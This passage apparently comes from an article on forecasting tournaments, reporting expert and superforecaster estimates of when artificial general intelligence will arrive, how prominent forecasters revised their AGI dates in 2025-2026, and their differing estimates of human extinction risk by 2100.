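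Forecasts of artificial general intelligence will take much longer to score. The panel defined it as AI that beats nine out of ten professionals at almost all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree it exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median year forecast is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

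Well-known forecasters tend to revise their AGI dates together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* found that only one of the people it tracked moved their date earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They were probably reacting to the same news.

The scored questions also do little to help choose between long-range forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. Participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views of such risks. The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and the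 AI specialists at 9 percent.
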